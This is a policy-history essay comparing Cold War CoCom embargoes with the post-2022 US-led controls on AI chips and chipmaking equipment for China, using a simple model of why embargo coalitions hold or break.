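In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to hold back Soviet technology. The historian Chris Miller similarly blames the Soviet strategy of copying, because Western chips had improved by the time Soviet engineers could reproduce a Western production line.

Soviet factory managers earned rewards for meeting output quotas, so they had good reason to avoid new processes, which might stop production for months. Separate institutes designed products that factories sometimes could not make, and secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work. A Soviet chipmaker that fell behind usually kept its customers because they had nowhere else to go, while a Western one lost them. Military projects suffered less from these problems because they had first claim on the best people and materials.

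A memory factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, shows how much could go wrong even without an embargo. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought the complete plant from a Japanese firm, with enough documentation to build more like it. The firm handed over the plant in December 1976. It could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of its capacity. The CIA blamed poor Soviet metal rather than the Japanese equipment. The technology was also becoming obsolete, and the Japanese firm stopped making this type of memory in 1976.

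The Soviet chemical industry had similar trouble. It imported a lot of Western equipment, but Hanson found that this kept it dependent instead of making it self-sufficient. At one plant, Soviet managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified the use of both hands and the number of turns. A plant where workers need such instructions is unlikely to improve on the equipment it buys.

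Equipment imports did sometimes work well, as with the bearing grinders. The milling machines that Toshiba and Kongsberg sold in breach of CoCom's rules helped make Soviet submarines quieter. In both cases, a military industry with a clear need got a machine it could use directly. The memory plant, however, needed good materials from other Soviet factories, and the embargo did not prevent those factories from making them.

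### How the two explanations fit together

An embargo can only deprive a country of technology it would otherwise have used, so it does less harm to a country that absorbs technology poorly. Hanson's judgement and Lind and Mastanduno's argument could both be right, because the first was about military capabilities, where Soviet absorption was best, and the second is mainly about the wider economy.

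The Soviet lag in chips is harder to attribute to one cause. Soviet versions of Western chips appeared three to seven years after the originals. If the Soviet Union had waited about five years for CoCom to release each chip and then spent at least three years copying it, the lag would have been at least eight years. The Soviet Union had little trouble getting samples earlier, so most of the delay must have come from making the chips.

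Soviet factories may have been slow to make chips because they lacked Western production machines or because they ran their machines badly. Only the lack of Western machines would be an effect of the embargo. The CIA blamed weak manufacturing for several odd features of Soviet chips, such as processors split across several chips when Western firms used one, but either problem could have caused that weakness.

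### What evidence would separate them

The most useful evidence would be production records from Soviet chip plants that had smuggled Western equipment. If these plants produced nearly as many working chips per batch as Western plants with the same machines, the main problem was a shortage of machines, and the embargo mattered a lot. If they produced far fewer, the main problem was the Soviet economy. The Yerevan plant produced far fewer, but it is a single case and used an unusual technology.

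Comparing controlled and uncontrolled industries suggests that access to Western goods was not decisive in general. The Soviet chemical industry lagged despite large imports, while Soviet tanks and artillery were about as good as Western ones even though CoCom banned all weapons sales. The comparison is imperfect because CoCom tended to control the fields where the West was furthest ahead, and tank technology changed much more slowly than chip technology.

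If the embargo mattered, Soviet copies should also have appeared sooner after the looser controls of the 1970s and later after the tighter ones of the early 1980s. The Soviets estimated that about 70 percent of the items they acquired in the West were under export control, and the National Academies panel found that this share was about the same in both periods. The steady share might mean that tighter enforcement achieved little, but governments had also put more goods under control, which would have raised the share even if smuggling had become harder. For example, the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon before it came under control in about 1980, and then kept acquiring it through smugglers.

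The best test would be to compare the Soviet Union with a similar planned economy that could buy Western technology freely. Yugoslavia, which was communist but not a CoCom target, is a poor match because it was much smaller and gave its firms more freedom. Russian chipmakers failed to catch up even after CoCom ended in 1994 and they could buy far more Western equipment, but by then they had lost much of their state funding and many of their customers, so their failure does not show whether the embargo had held them back.

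## Why do embargo coalitions hold or break?

Whether a member stays in an embargo coalition depends largely on what it expects to lose by leaving. A member can usually earn more by selling than by refusing, especially while the other members honor the embargo. CoCom nevertheless lasted 44 years, whereas Russia left Napoleon's embargo after three and a half.

### The incentive to defect

Suppose five suppliers each have sales worth 5 a year to a target. If all of them withhold, each loses those sales but gains security worth 8, which leaves it 3 better off. If one supplier keeps selling, it picks up some of the others' customers and its sales rise from 5 to 15. It gains 10, but the embargo fails and no supplier gets the security benefit.

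| Outcome | Each supplier that withholds | Each supplier that sells |
|---|---|---|
| All five sell | – | 0 |
| All five withhold | +3 | – |
| One sells, four withhold | −5 | +10 |

A lone defector gets 10 instead of 3, so withholding is stable only if a defector expects to lose more than 7 elsewhere. The other four members each go from 3 to −5, a combined loss of 32. The coalition therefore has a lot to gain from preventing the defection, but no member can prevent it just by keeping its own promise.

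Suspicion alone can break a coalition. If a member thinks another supplier will sell with probability *p*, its expected payoff from withholding is 3 − 8*p*. Once *p* exceeds 0.375, the member would be better off with no embargo, even if it never wanted to cheat.

Firms have a stronger incentive to defect than governments because a firm keeps the profit from its sales, while the whole country shares the security the embargo provides. A firm that cares only about its sales loses 5 by obeying and gains 10 by selling secretly, so it will obey only if it expects to lose more than 15 by cheating. An embargo can therefore fail even when governments keep their promises to each other, because they cannot control their exporters.

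### What can outweigh the gain

The most direct deterrent is a penalty. CoCom had none for its members, but the United States did. The Battle Act of 1951 denied American financial aid to any country that allowed strategic exports to the embargoed communist states (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). This threat presumably weakened as Western Europe recovered and needed less aid. Napoleon's penalty was invasion, which worked only while he had an army available.

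A penalty also has to be believable, and punishing an ally hurts the country that does it. The United States can threaten to cut foreign firms off from American components, but this gives them a reason to design products without those components. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005 under restrictions of this kind. Other causes may have contributed, but a country that uses the threat too often will weaken it, because foreign firms will rely less on its components.

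Compensation can work too. In the example, the four loyal members could pay the fifth slightly more than 7 to stay, at a cost of about 1.75 each, and still come out ahead. Three members could not afford to keep the other two, because each would have to pay almost 4.7 to protect a gain of 3. Compensating everyone requires one member with much more at stake. If one supplier valued the embargo at 40 instead of 8, it could pay 7 to each of the other four and have 7 left. The United States was in roughly this position in CoCom's early years. Its aid was both a payment and a penalty, because a country would lose it by selling.

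Repeated dealings give members another reason to stay. Suppose a breach ends the embargo for good, so a defector gets 10 once and nothing afterward, while a loyal member would have got 3 every year. Defecting is no better than staying if members value a gain next year at 70 percent or more of the same gain now. But if a member can sell secretly for three years before anyone notices, getting 10 each year, the threshold rises to 89 percent.

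Members also have more reason to defect if they expect the embargo to end. If they expect the target to have substitutes after three years, staying loyal brings at most 9, less than the 10 from selling immediately. The time the target needs to find substitutes therefore affects both how long the coalition holds and how much the embargo slows the target.

Members that fear the target enough don't need these inducements. In the example, a supplier that values the embargo at more than 15 will withhold as long as the others do. One that values it at less than 5 would lose from the embargo even if everyone complied.

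Small coalitions are easier to hold together. If each member has a 5 percent chance of breaking ranks in a given year, a coalition of two has a 90 percent chance of getting through the year intact. For five members the chance is 77 percent, and for 17, CoCom's final membership, it is 42 percent. It is also easier to work out who made a forbidden sale when there are few suppliers. But a small coalition is useful only if it includes every important supplier.

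### What the sanctions statistics measure

Statistical studies of sanctions cover many more cases than the history of technology embargoes offers. The best-known count is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. Their 1990 edition lists 115 cases since 1914 and classes 40 of them, about 35 percent, as successes. They used a scale of 1 to 4 to rate both how far the target did what the sender wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A product of 9 or more counted as a success. The third edition, co-written with Barbara Oegg and published in 2007, lists 204 cases and again classes about a third as successes. Elliott cautions in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the cases are too varied to generalise from easily.

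Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five, which reduces the success rate to 4 percent. He judged that direct or indirect force settled 18 of the others, that eight lacked evidence that the target had made the concession, that six were not economic sanctions as he defined them, and that three were indeterminate. The result depends heavily on the 18 cases involving force, because sanctions may have helped in some of them. Counting all 18 as successes would raise the rate to 20 percent.

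Both counts leave out threats that worked. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which a government threatened or imposed sanctions, including 567 in which it only threatened them. The success rate varies by a factor of two, depending on what counts as success and whether one includes ongoing cases or those with no known outcome.

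| What counts as success | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, at least partly | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 40.8% | 56% |
| The sender got more of what it wanted than the target did | 32.2% | 44% |

If settlements count as successes, 45 percent of the successes came before the sender had imposed anything. This creates a selection bias in studies of imposed sanctions. Suppose governments threaten 100 targets and 40 give in at once. If sanctions then move 15 of the 60 more stubborn targets, the success rate for imposed sanctions is 25 percent, even though the policy as a whole worked in 55 cases. Researchers can add further bias by choosing famous cases, because embargoes often become famous by dragging on without success.

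The New York Times (2022) reported that senders in the Global Sanctions Database, which covers only imposed sanctions, at least partly achieved about half of their goals and fully achieved about 35 percent. This database has a different weakness, because it takes outcomes from official statements, mostly by the governments that imposed the sanctions. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, advise caution with such statements when governments end sanctions after many years, because their aims may have changed.

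All these success rates measure changes in the target's policy, so they cannot be used to estimate technological delay. Pape treats a "strategic embargo", which withholds critical goods to prevent or delay military improvements, as a separate strategy. The coding manual for the 1,412 cases lists the denial of strategic materials among the issues in dispute, but it still classifies the outcome as a concession, a settlement, a stalemate or a retreat by the sender. The studies can still provide evidence about coalitions.

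### Do more members help?

Early tests on the data from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* tended to find that sanctions worked less well when more countries backed them. Selection may again be part of the reason, since a government has less need to recruit allies when the target is weak enough to coerce alone.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin found that governments cooperated more on sanctions when an international institution had called for them and when the country leading them accepted high costs itself. Accepting those costs makes the leader's commitment believable, so allies have less reason to fear that it will make a deal with the target and leave them with the losses.

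Daniel Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) compared two explanations for the poor record of large coalitions: that members struggled to agree on a common demand, and that they agreed but later defected. He found more support for the second. Coalitions without the backing of an international organisation tended to break up as members gave in to domestic pressure or to the profits from selling, while those with it did better.

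Newer data make coalitions look more successful. Among the 1,412 cases, the target gave in at least partly in 51 percent of multilateral cases and 31 percent of unilateral ones. These figures don't allow for other differences between the cases, but Bapat and Morgan (2009) also found in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* that multilateral sanctions worked more often. The result depended on the number of issues and on whether an institution was involved. Senders who make a single demand all want the target to move in the same direction. When they make several, the target can split the coalition by satisfying some senders on one issue, unless an institution holds them to a common position.

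The later *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) found that only institutions and severe costs to the target consistently predicted success across different statistical models. Institutions could look more helpful than they are if governments use them mainly when they already agree. Still, the finding fits the example, in which members need a way to detect and respond to breaches.

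Economic damage is a more relevant measure for technology embargoes than political concessions, and coalitions do better on this measure too. Felbermayr and colleagues conclude from several studies that multilateral sanctions have significantly stronger economic effects than unilateral ones. They also find that the countries imposing sanctions usually suffer only small, short-lived losses. This is partly because large countries tend to sanction small ones, so the losses from an embargo on a leading economy could be larger or last longer.

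Large countries outside the coalition can undo much of an embargo's damage by trading with the target. China and India bought 26 percent of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 percent in early 2023, after European buyers had mostly withdrawn. But oil is easy to sell to other buyers, whereas a target that needs a machine made only by coalition members has no outside supplier to turn to.

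### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, West European governments supported a pipeline that would bring them Siberian gas, and their firms had contracts to supply equipment for it. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American firms from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to those firms' foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that used American licences, even for contracts already signed.

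European governments told their firms to deliver anyway. Margaret Thatcher, usually one of Reagan's closest allies, complained that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and the French foreign minister accused the United States of economic warfare against its allies. Washington cut several of the firms off from American supplies but lifted the sanctions that November, after the allies agreed to study a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the Soviet Union as "virtually unaffected".

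The allies had never agreed to withhold this equipment, so they did not break a promise. CoCom allowed members to sell equipment for oil and gas exploration. Washington was trying to use trade controls to punish Soviet conduct in Poland, and CoCom's other members had long objected to using them this way. Many Europeans also expected the pipeline to bring jobs, gas and better relations with Moscow.

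In the example, this is a member that values the embargo at, say, 2 instead of 8. It would lose 3 even if everyone complied, and only a penalty of more than 13 would stop it from selling. Washington threatened the firms, but their governments were pressing them to deliver. A harsher penalty would have damaged NATO, which mattered much more to American security than the pipeline. The United States also hadn't accepted the kind of cost that Martin found persuades other countries. Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, so American farmers kept selling while European manufacturers were expected to stop.

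### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair was a true defection, but by firms rather than governments. Around 1980 the Soviet Union wanted machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. According to Wrubel, it had learned from the American spy John Walker that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trade organisation approached a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls.

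CoCom's rules forbade Toshiba Machine from selling eight milling machines to the Soviet Union. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* describes how the company relabelled them as simpler models to get them past the Japanese trade ministry. When Soviet officials visited the factory, engineers showed them only basic functions during working hours and demonstrated the machines' full capabilities after everyone else had left. The contract was worth about $17 million, and the company delivered the machines in 1983 and 1984.

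Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet order in the mid-1970s, then saw a French competitor, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill it. When the Soviet buyers came back, the company's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". This fits the example of a supplier that gains nothing by refusing because it expects someone else to sell. The account comes from an inquiry that Toshiba itself commissioned, so the company had an interest in blaming the French. But French officials did not deny selling such machines. They described them as only slightly above CoCom's limits and said CoCom had not worked very well at the time.

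Honest exporters had lost business to French firms before. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused at first, then changed its mind because the Soviet Union could buy similar presses from France. CoCom still rejected the sale because France had never admitted to supplying any. Cyril Bath lost the order because it had followed the rules, while France had not asked for CoCom's approval.

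Toshiba Machine also had little reason to expect punishment. Wrubel says that until this affair, the United States had overlooked evasions by its allies for fear of destroying CoCom. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. An employee of the trading company eventually reported the sale, but the executives stuck to their account and the ministry's first inquiry failed. Police investigated only after news of the sale had leaked to the press in March 1987. By then, Toshiba employees had burned documents in the factory's furnaces.

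By then the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale had expired, so in March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives only of supplying parts and software afterwards (*Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, Los Angeles Times).

The American reaction was much more severe. Members of Congress proposed banning all Toshiba imports for up to five years, which could have cost the group $2.8 billion a year. The contract was worth $17 million, so even a 1 percent chance of losing one year's American sales would have made it a bad deal for Toshiba as a whole. But its subsidiary made the decision, and no earlier case suggested that Congress would react so strongly. In 1988 Congress settled on narrower penalties, including a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine.

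The administration opposed mandatory penalties. In a 1987 statement published by the Reagan Library, President Reagan said the problem was broader than these two firms. A government briefing paper in the CIA's archive argued that stronger controls in the member countries would be the most effective response, and reported that Japan and Norway had already agreed to improve theirs. Relying on national controls made sense if the main problem was that firms could cheat without their governments noticing. Both governments had much more to lose from a quarrel with Washington than from a lost machine order, and only they could inspect the factories and prosecute the exporters.

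### When a coalition lasts

The pipeline and Toshiba cases suggest that members first need to agree on what to withhold, and that each government then has to enforce this on its own firms. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a fairly short list of goods with clear military uses. The United States always wanted a longer list. In the 1980s, its own control list had 214 categories, of which only 124 matched CoCom's. It could ban exports of the other goods unilaterally, but Soviet buyers could often get them from U.S. allies.

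CoCom also benefited from how little its members traded with the Soviet bloc. Wrubel cites 1.7 percent of exports for the United States and 2 to 6 percent of trade for the larger West European countries. The share was 10 to 25 percent for some neutral countries, several of which stayed outside CoCom and became routes for embargoed goods. Their neutrality was already a reason to stay out, but they also had the most trade to lose by joining.

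Most CoCom members belonged to NATO, and Japan was also an American ally, so they dealt with each other constantly on matters more important than machine tools. These ties probably did more to hold CoCom together than its rules. A member that openly ignored the embargo risked its relations with the United States, which protected it. The United States also depended on the alliance, which limited how hard it could push the other members, as the pipeline dispute showed.

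CoCom lasted a long time, though it was not always strict. In 1977, its members refused few requests for exceptions. This leniency made it easier for members to stay, but it also let more goods through. A coalition that wants to last for decades may have to accept a narrower embargo than its most determined member would like.

CoCom's members disbanded it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia, and has no named target. The members keep a common control list, but each government decides for itself what to sell. CoCom's former members still had the officials, the lists and the habit of cooperating, but they no longer shared an enemy they feared enough to let one another veto their exports.

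## Has the coalition behind the chip controls on China held since 2022?

No government whose firms supply something China cannot easily replace has dropped its controls, so the coalition has held in that important respect. But Chinese firms have still obtained many chips and machines, and the United States has been the coalition's least predictable member since 2025.

The coalition has no equivalent of CoCom. The Wassenaar Arrangement was of little use against China, partly because Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates to the control lists, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts. Washington instead made separate arrangements with the few governments that mattered most, and used American law to bind firms elsewhere.

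### Who can withhold what

The American firms Nvidia and AMD design many of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The chips need fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Chipmakers print the circuits with lithography machines. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It also makes most of the older kind, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make other machines that chip factories need.

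Five governments could therefore withhold most of what matters, whereas CoCom eventually had 17 members. But their firms sell far more to China than CoCom's members sold to the Soviet bloc. China provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and an even bigger share of Applied Materials' and Tokyo Electron's, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must offset these uneven costs to keep its allies cooperating. So far Washington has offered them nothing comparable to the aid it gave CoCom's early members.

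### How American law binds foreign firms

American export controls normally apply to goods that leave the United States or contain enough American parts. The foreign direct product rule, which cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, also applies to goods made abroad using certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential machines depend on them. The goods must also be going to a country or buyer that the rule covers. The firm that makes them then needs an American licence, even if the goods never enter the United States. If it sells without one, Washington can fine it or cut it off from American machines and parts.

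The rule also let Washington stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for other Chinese customers without waiting for Taiwan's government to act.

Reagan tried something similar with European firms over the Siberian pipeline and had to give up. The threat is probably stronger against ASML, which needs American components, including light sources from its own plant in San Diego. But Washington could lose the cooperation it already has if it carries out the threat. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that angry allies could delay new restrictions or, at worst, roll back existing ones, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly.

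Washington has often exempted governments that adopt similar controls themselves, while keeping the threat of imposing its own. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. That September, the Dutch government had updated its own controls and taken over the licensing of two ASML machines from Washington. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, treats the Dutch case as proof that bargaining works. It is only one case, but Washington got continued controls on the machines and the Dutch got to decide on their own exports.

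### Widening the controls, 2022–2025

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of machines for making them. The Dutch had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, but Chinese firms could still buy its best DUV machines, as well as many Japanese tools. Japan began to control exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, although Park notes that some Japanese politicians and executives worried about provoking Beijing and losing customers. Dutch controls on top-end DUV machines took effect that September. For nine to eleven months, American toolmakers had to refuse some orders that Japanese and Dutch competitors could still accept.

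Nvidia had meanwhile designed slightly slower chips that stayed just under the American limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, tightened those limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also began to require licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, including some in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass them on to China. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips use and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

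Washington gave waivers to some allied firms. It let Samsung and SK Hynix keep importing American machines for their large memory factories in China. Without the waivers, controls aimed at Chinese companies would also have damaged South Korea's largest companies.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its most ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups. A small group of close allies could import chips almost freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not import them at all. For everyone else the rule set caps:

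- A company could import the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence.
- Each country could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
- Approved cloud companies could exceed these caps, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

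The caps made it harder for smugglers to evade the controls by moving to a new country. The rule also put several American partners, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, in the same middle group as countries that were likely smuggling routes. India and Israel were among those that complained. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

| Date | Measure | Effect on the embargo |
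|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States restricts advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| July–September 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | United States lowers its chip limits and covers more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | United States adds memory and 140 organisations | Tighter |
| January 2025 | United States issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
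| April 2025 | United States stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | United States abandons the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | United States allows the H20 again | Looser |
| January 2026 | United States eases licensing for better chips, including the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | United States restricts remote access to chips | Tighter |

### The H20 and the H200

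Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the limits of October 2023. The Trump administration stopped sales of the chip in April 2025, agreed in July to allow them again, and in August arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. That December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200, for a 25 percent share. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licences for such chips with case-by-case review.

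Nvidia earned $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The company had stopped selling the H200 there by the time it reported these results in November.

Such sales pay for American research and may keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. Washington had also never promised its allies that it would withhold these particular chips. But Lisa Martin found that allies cooperate more when the leading country itself accepts high costs, which suggests that the sales damaged cooperation. An American firm was earning money from advanced chips while Washington asked the Dutch and Japanese to turn down orders for machines. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) reports that the Dutch politician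 Bart Groothuis made this complaint in November 2026.

The United States has also traded away controls in its wider dealings with China. In 2025, as part of a truce that included Chinese rare-earth exports, Trump suspended for a year a rule that would have extended restrictions to firms owned by companies on the Entity List. Allies might reasonably expect him to bargain with other controls.

### Pax Silica

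The Trump administration has tried to build a broader coalition of its own. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals. The initiative promotes joint investment and export controls but, unlike CoCom, cannot veto members' sales. About two dozen countries have joined. In June 2026, governments of 35 countries and regions signed a looser statement on AI cooperation. In July, representatives of 29 countries founded a rival organisation in Shanghai, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*.

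Kazakhstan joined both groupings. The State Department then drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories that they could not combine Pax Silica with competing initiatives. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

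The penalty in the draft is exclusion from Pax Silica, and an excluded member would lose access to shared investment projects. That is mild compared with the penalty under the Battle Act, which was the loss of American aid. Kazakhstan matters to Washington for its minerals. It makes none of the embargoed chips or machines, so its departure would hardly affect the controls. A large membership can help find new sources of minerals, but the chip controls depend on a handful of suppliers.

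### Stockpiles

Chinese firms bought heavily while they could. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. So more than half must have arrived after the Dutch tightened their controls.

These sales were mostly legal, because the Dutch controls covered only the best DUV machines. Many of the machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and China would have bought some of them without any embargo. But some make AI chips, and the timing suggests Chinese firms bought early because they expected further restrictions. Each announcement of future controls gives them a reason to do this again.

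### Smuggling

Southeast Asia became the main smuggling concern after Washington tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that new controls on Southeast Asian countries would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Officials added Brazil to their list of risky destinations in November 2026, which fits the prediction but does not prove that smugglers had moved there.

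The biggest known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That made it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The total equals about 115,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. But it covers everything Megaspeed imported, so it is only an upper limit on what the company could have smuggled. Megaspeed also rented out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was legal even when the customers were Chinese.

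American officials were slow to act. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) cites dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

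The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about the delay. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Washington delayed enforcing the embargo for the sake of better relations with the country it targeted.

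No court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the company denies wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion without claiming that any took place. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that one of the seven firms belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which calls its listing a mistake. Singapore has investigated whether exporters made false declarations about servers that were shipped to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere. Malaysia is also investigating re-exports and says it will tell its data centres not to serve the listed firms.

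Experts disagree about how much the listing will achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, noted that it lacked "Footnote 4", a mark on the Entity List that widens the foreign direct product rule for a particular buyer. He argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's AI chips without the footnote, since TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate version of the rule already covers the most advanced chips worldwide. Under the listing, officials will also normally refuse a licence. The missing footnote therefore probably matters mainly for slower chips.

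### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can use a chip over the internet does not need to smuggle it. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. At those shares, renting would add a third to the computing power Chinese firms had at home by the end of 2026, and half by the end of 2027.

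These forecasts date from before the United States restricted remote access on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre gives too much computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit equals about 760 H100s, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one company import each year without a licence. Developers train leading models on clusters more than a hundred times that size.

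The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. It also covers some chips already abroad. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep serving these customers. Suppliers must find out who a centre's customers are, and if the centre will not disclose enough, the law treats the supplier as knowing that it needs a licence.

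In a separate provision, the rule requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. There are several exemptions:

- Companies with headquarters in the United States, or an American parent, do not need these licences in the five countries, provided the exporter reports the shipment.
- Data centres may go above the limit for Chinese customers if the computing power only runs a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks videos or products for users.
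- The United Arab Emirates gets special treatment. Approved firms there need no licence, and officials normally grant one to others.

The rule's effect will depend on licensing. Officials will decide applications from data centres case by case, and could refuse many or very few. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress has not passed the bill, so a data centre could argue that BIS lacks the power it is now using.

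BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual sign of how divided the administration was. The rule will also hurt some friendly countries. Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption unless they already have a special approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which had also tried to control the spread of chips to third countries.

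### The Shenzhen meeting and the MATCH Act

Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect. China had threatened countermeasures, but the meeting was friendly, and the two sides announced no agreement on chips. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account mentioned chips. In a television interview that week, Trump said he might let Nvidia sell its more powerful Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once it had something better. This is close to the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan rejected in 2022.

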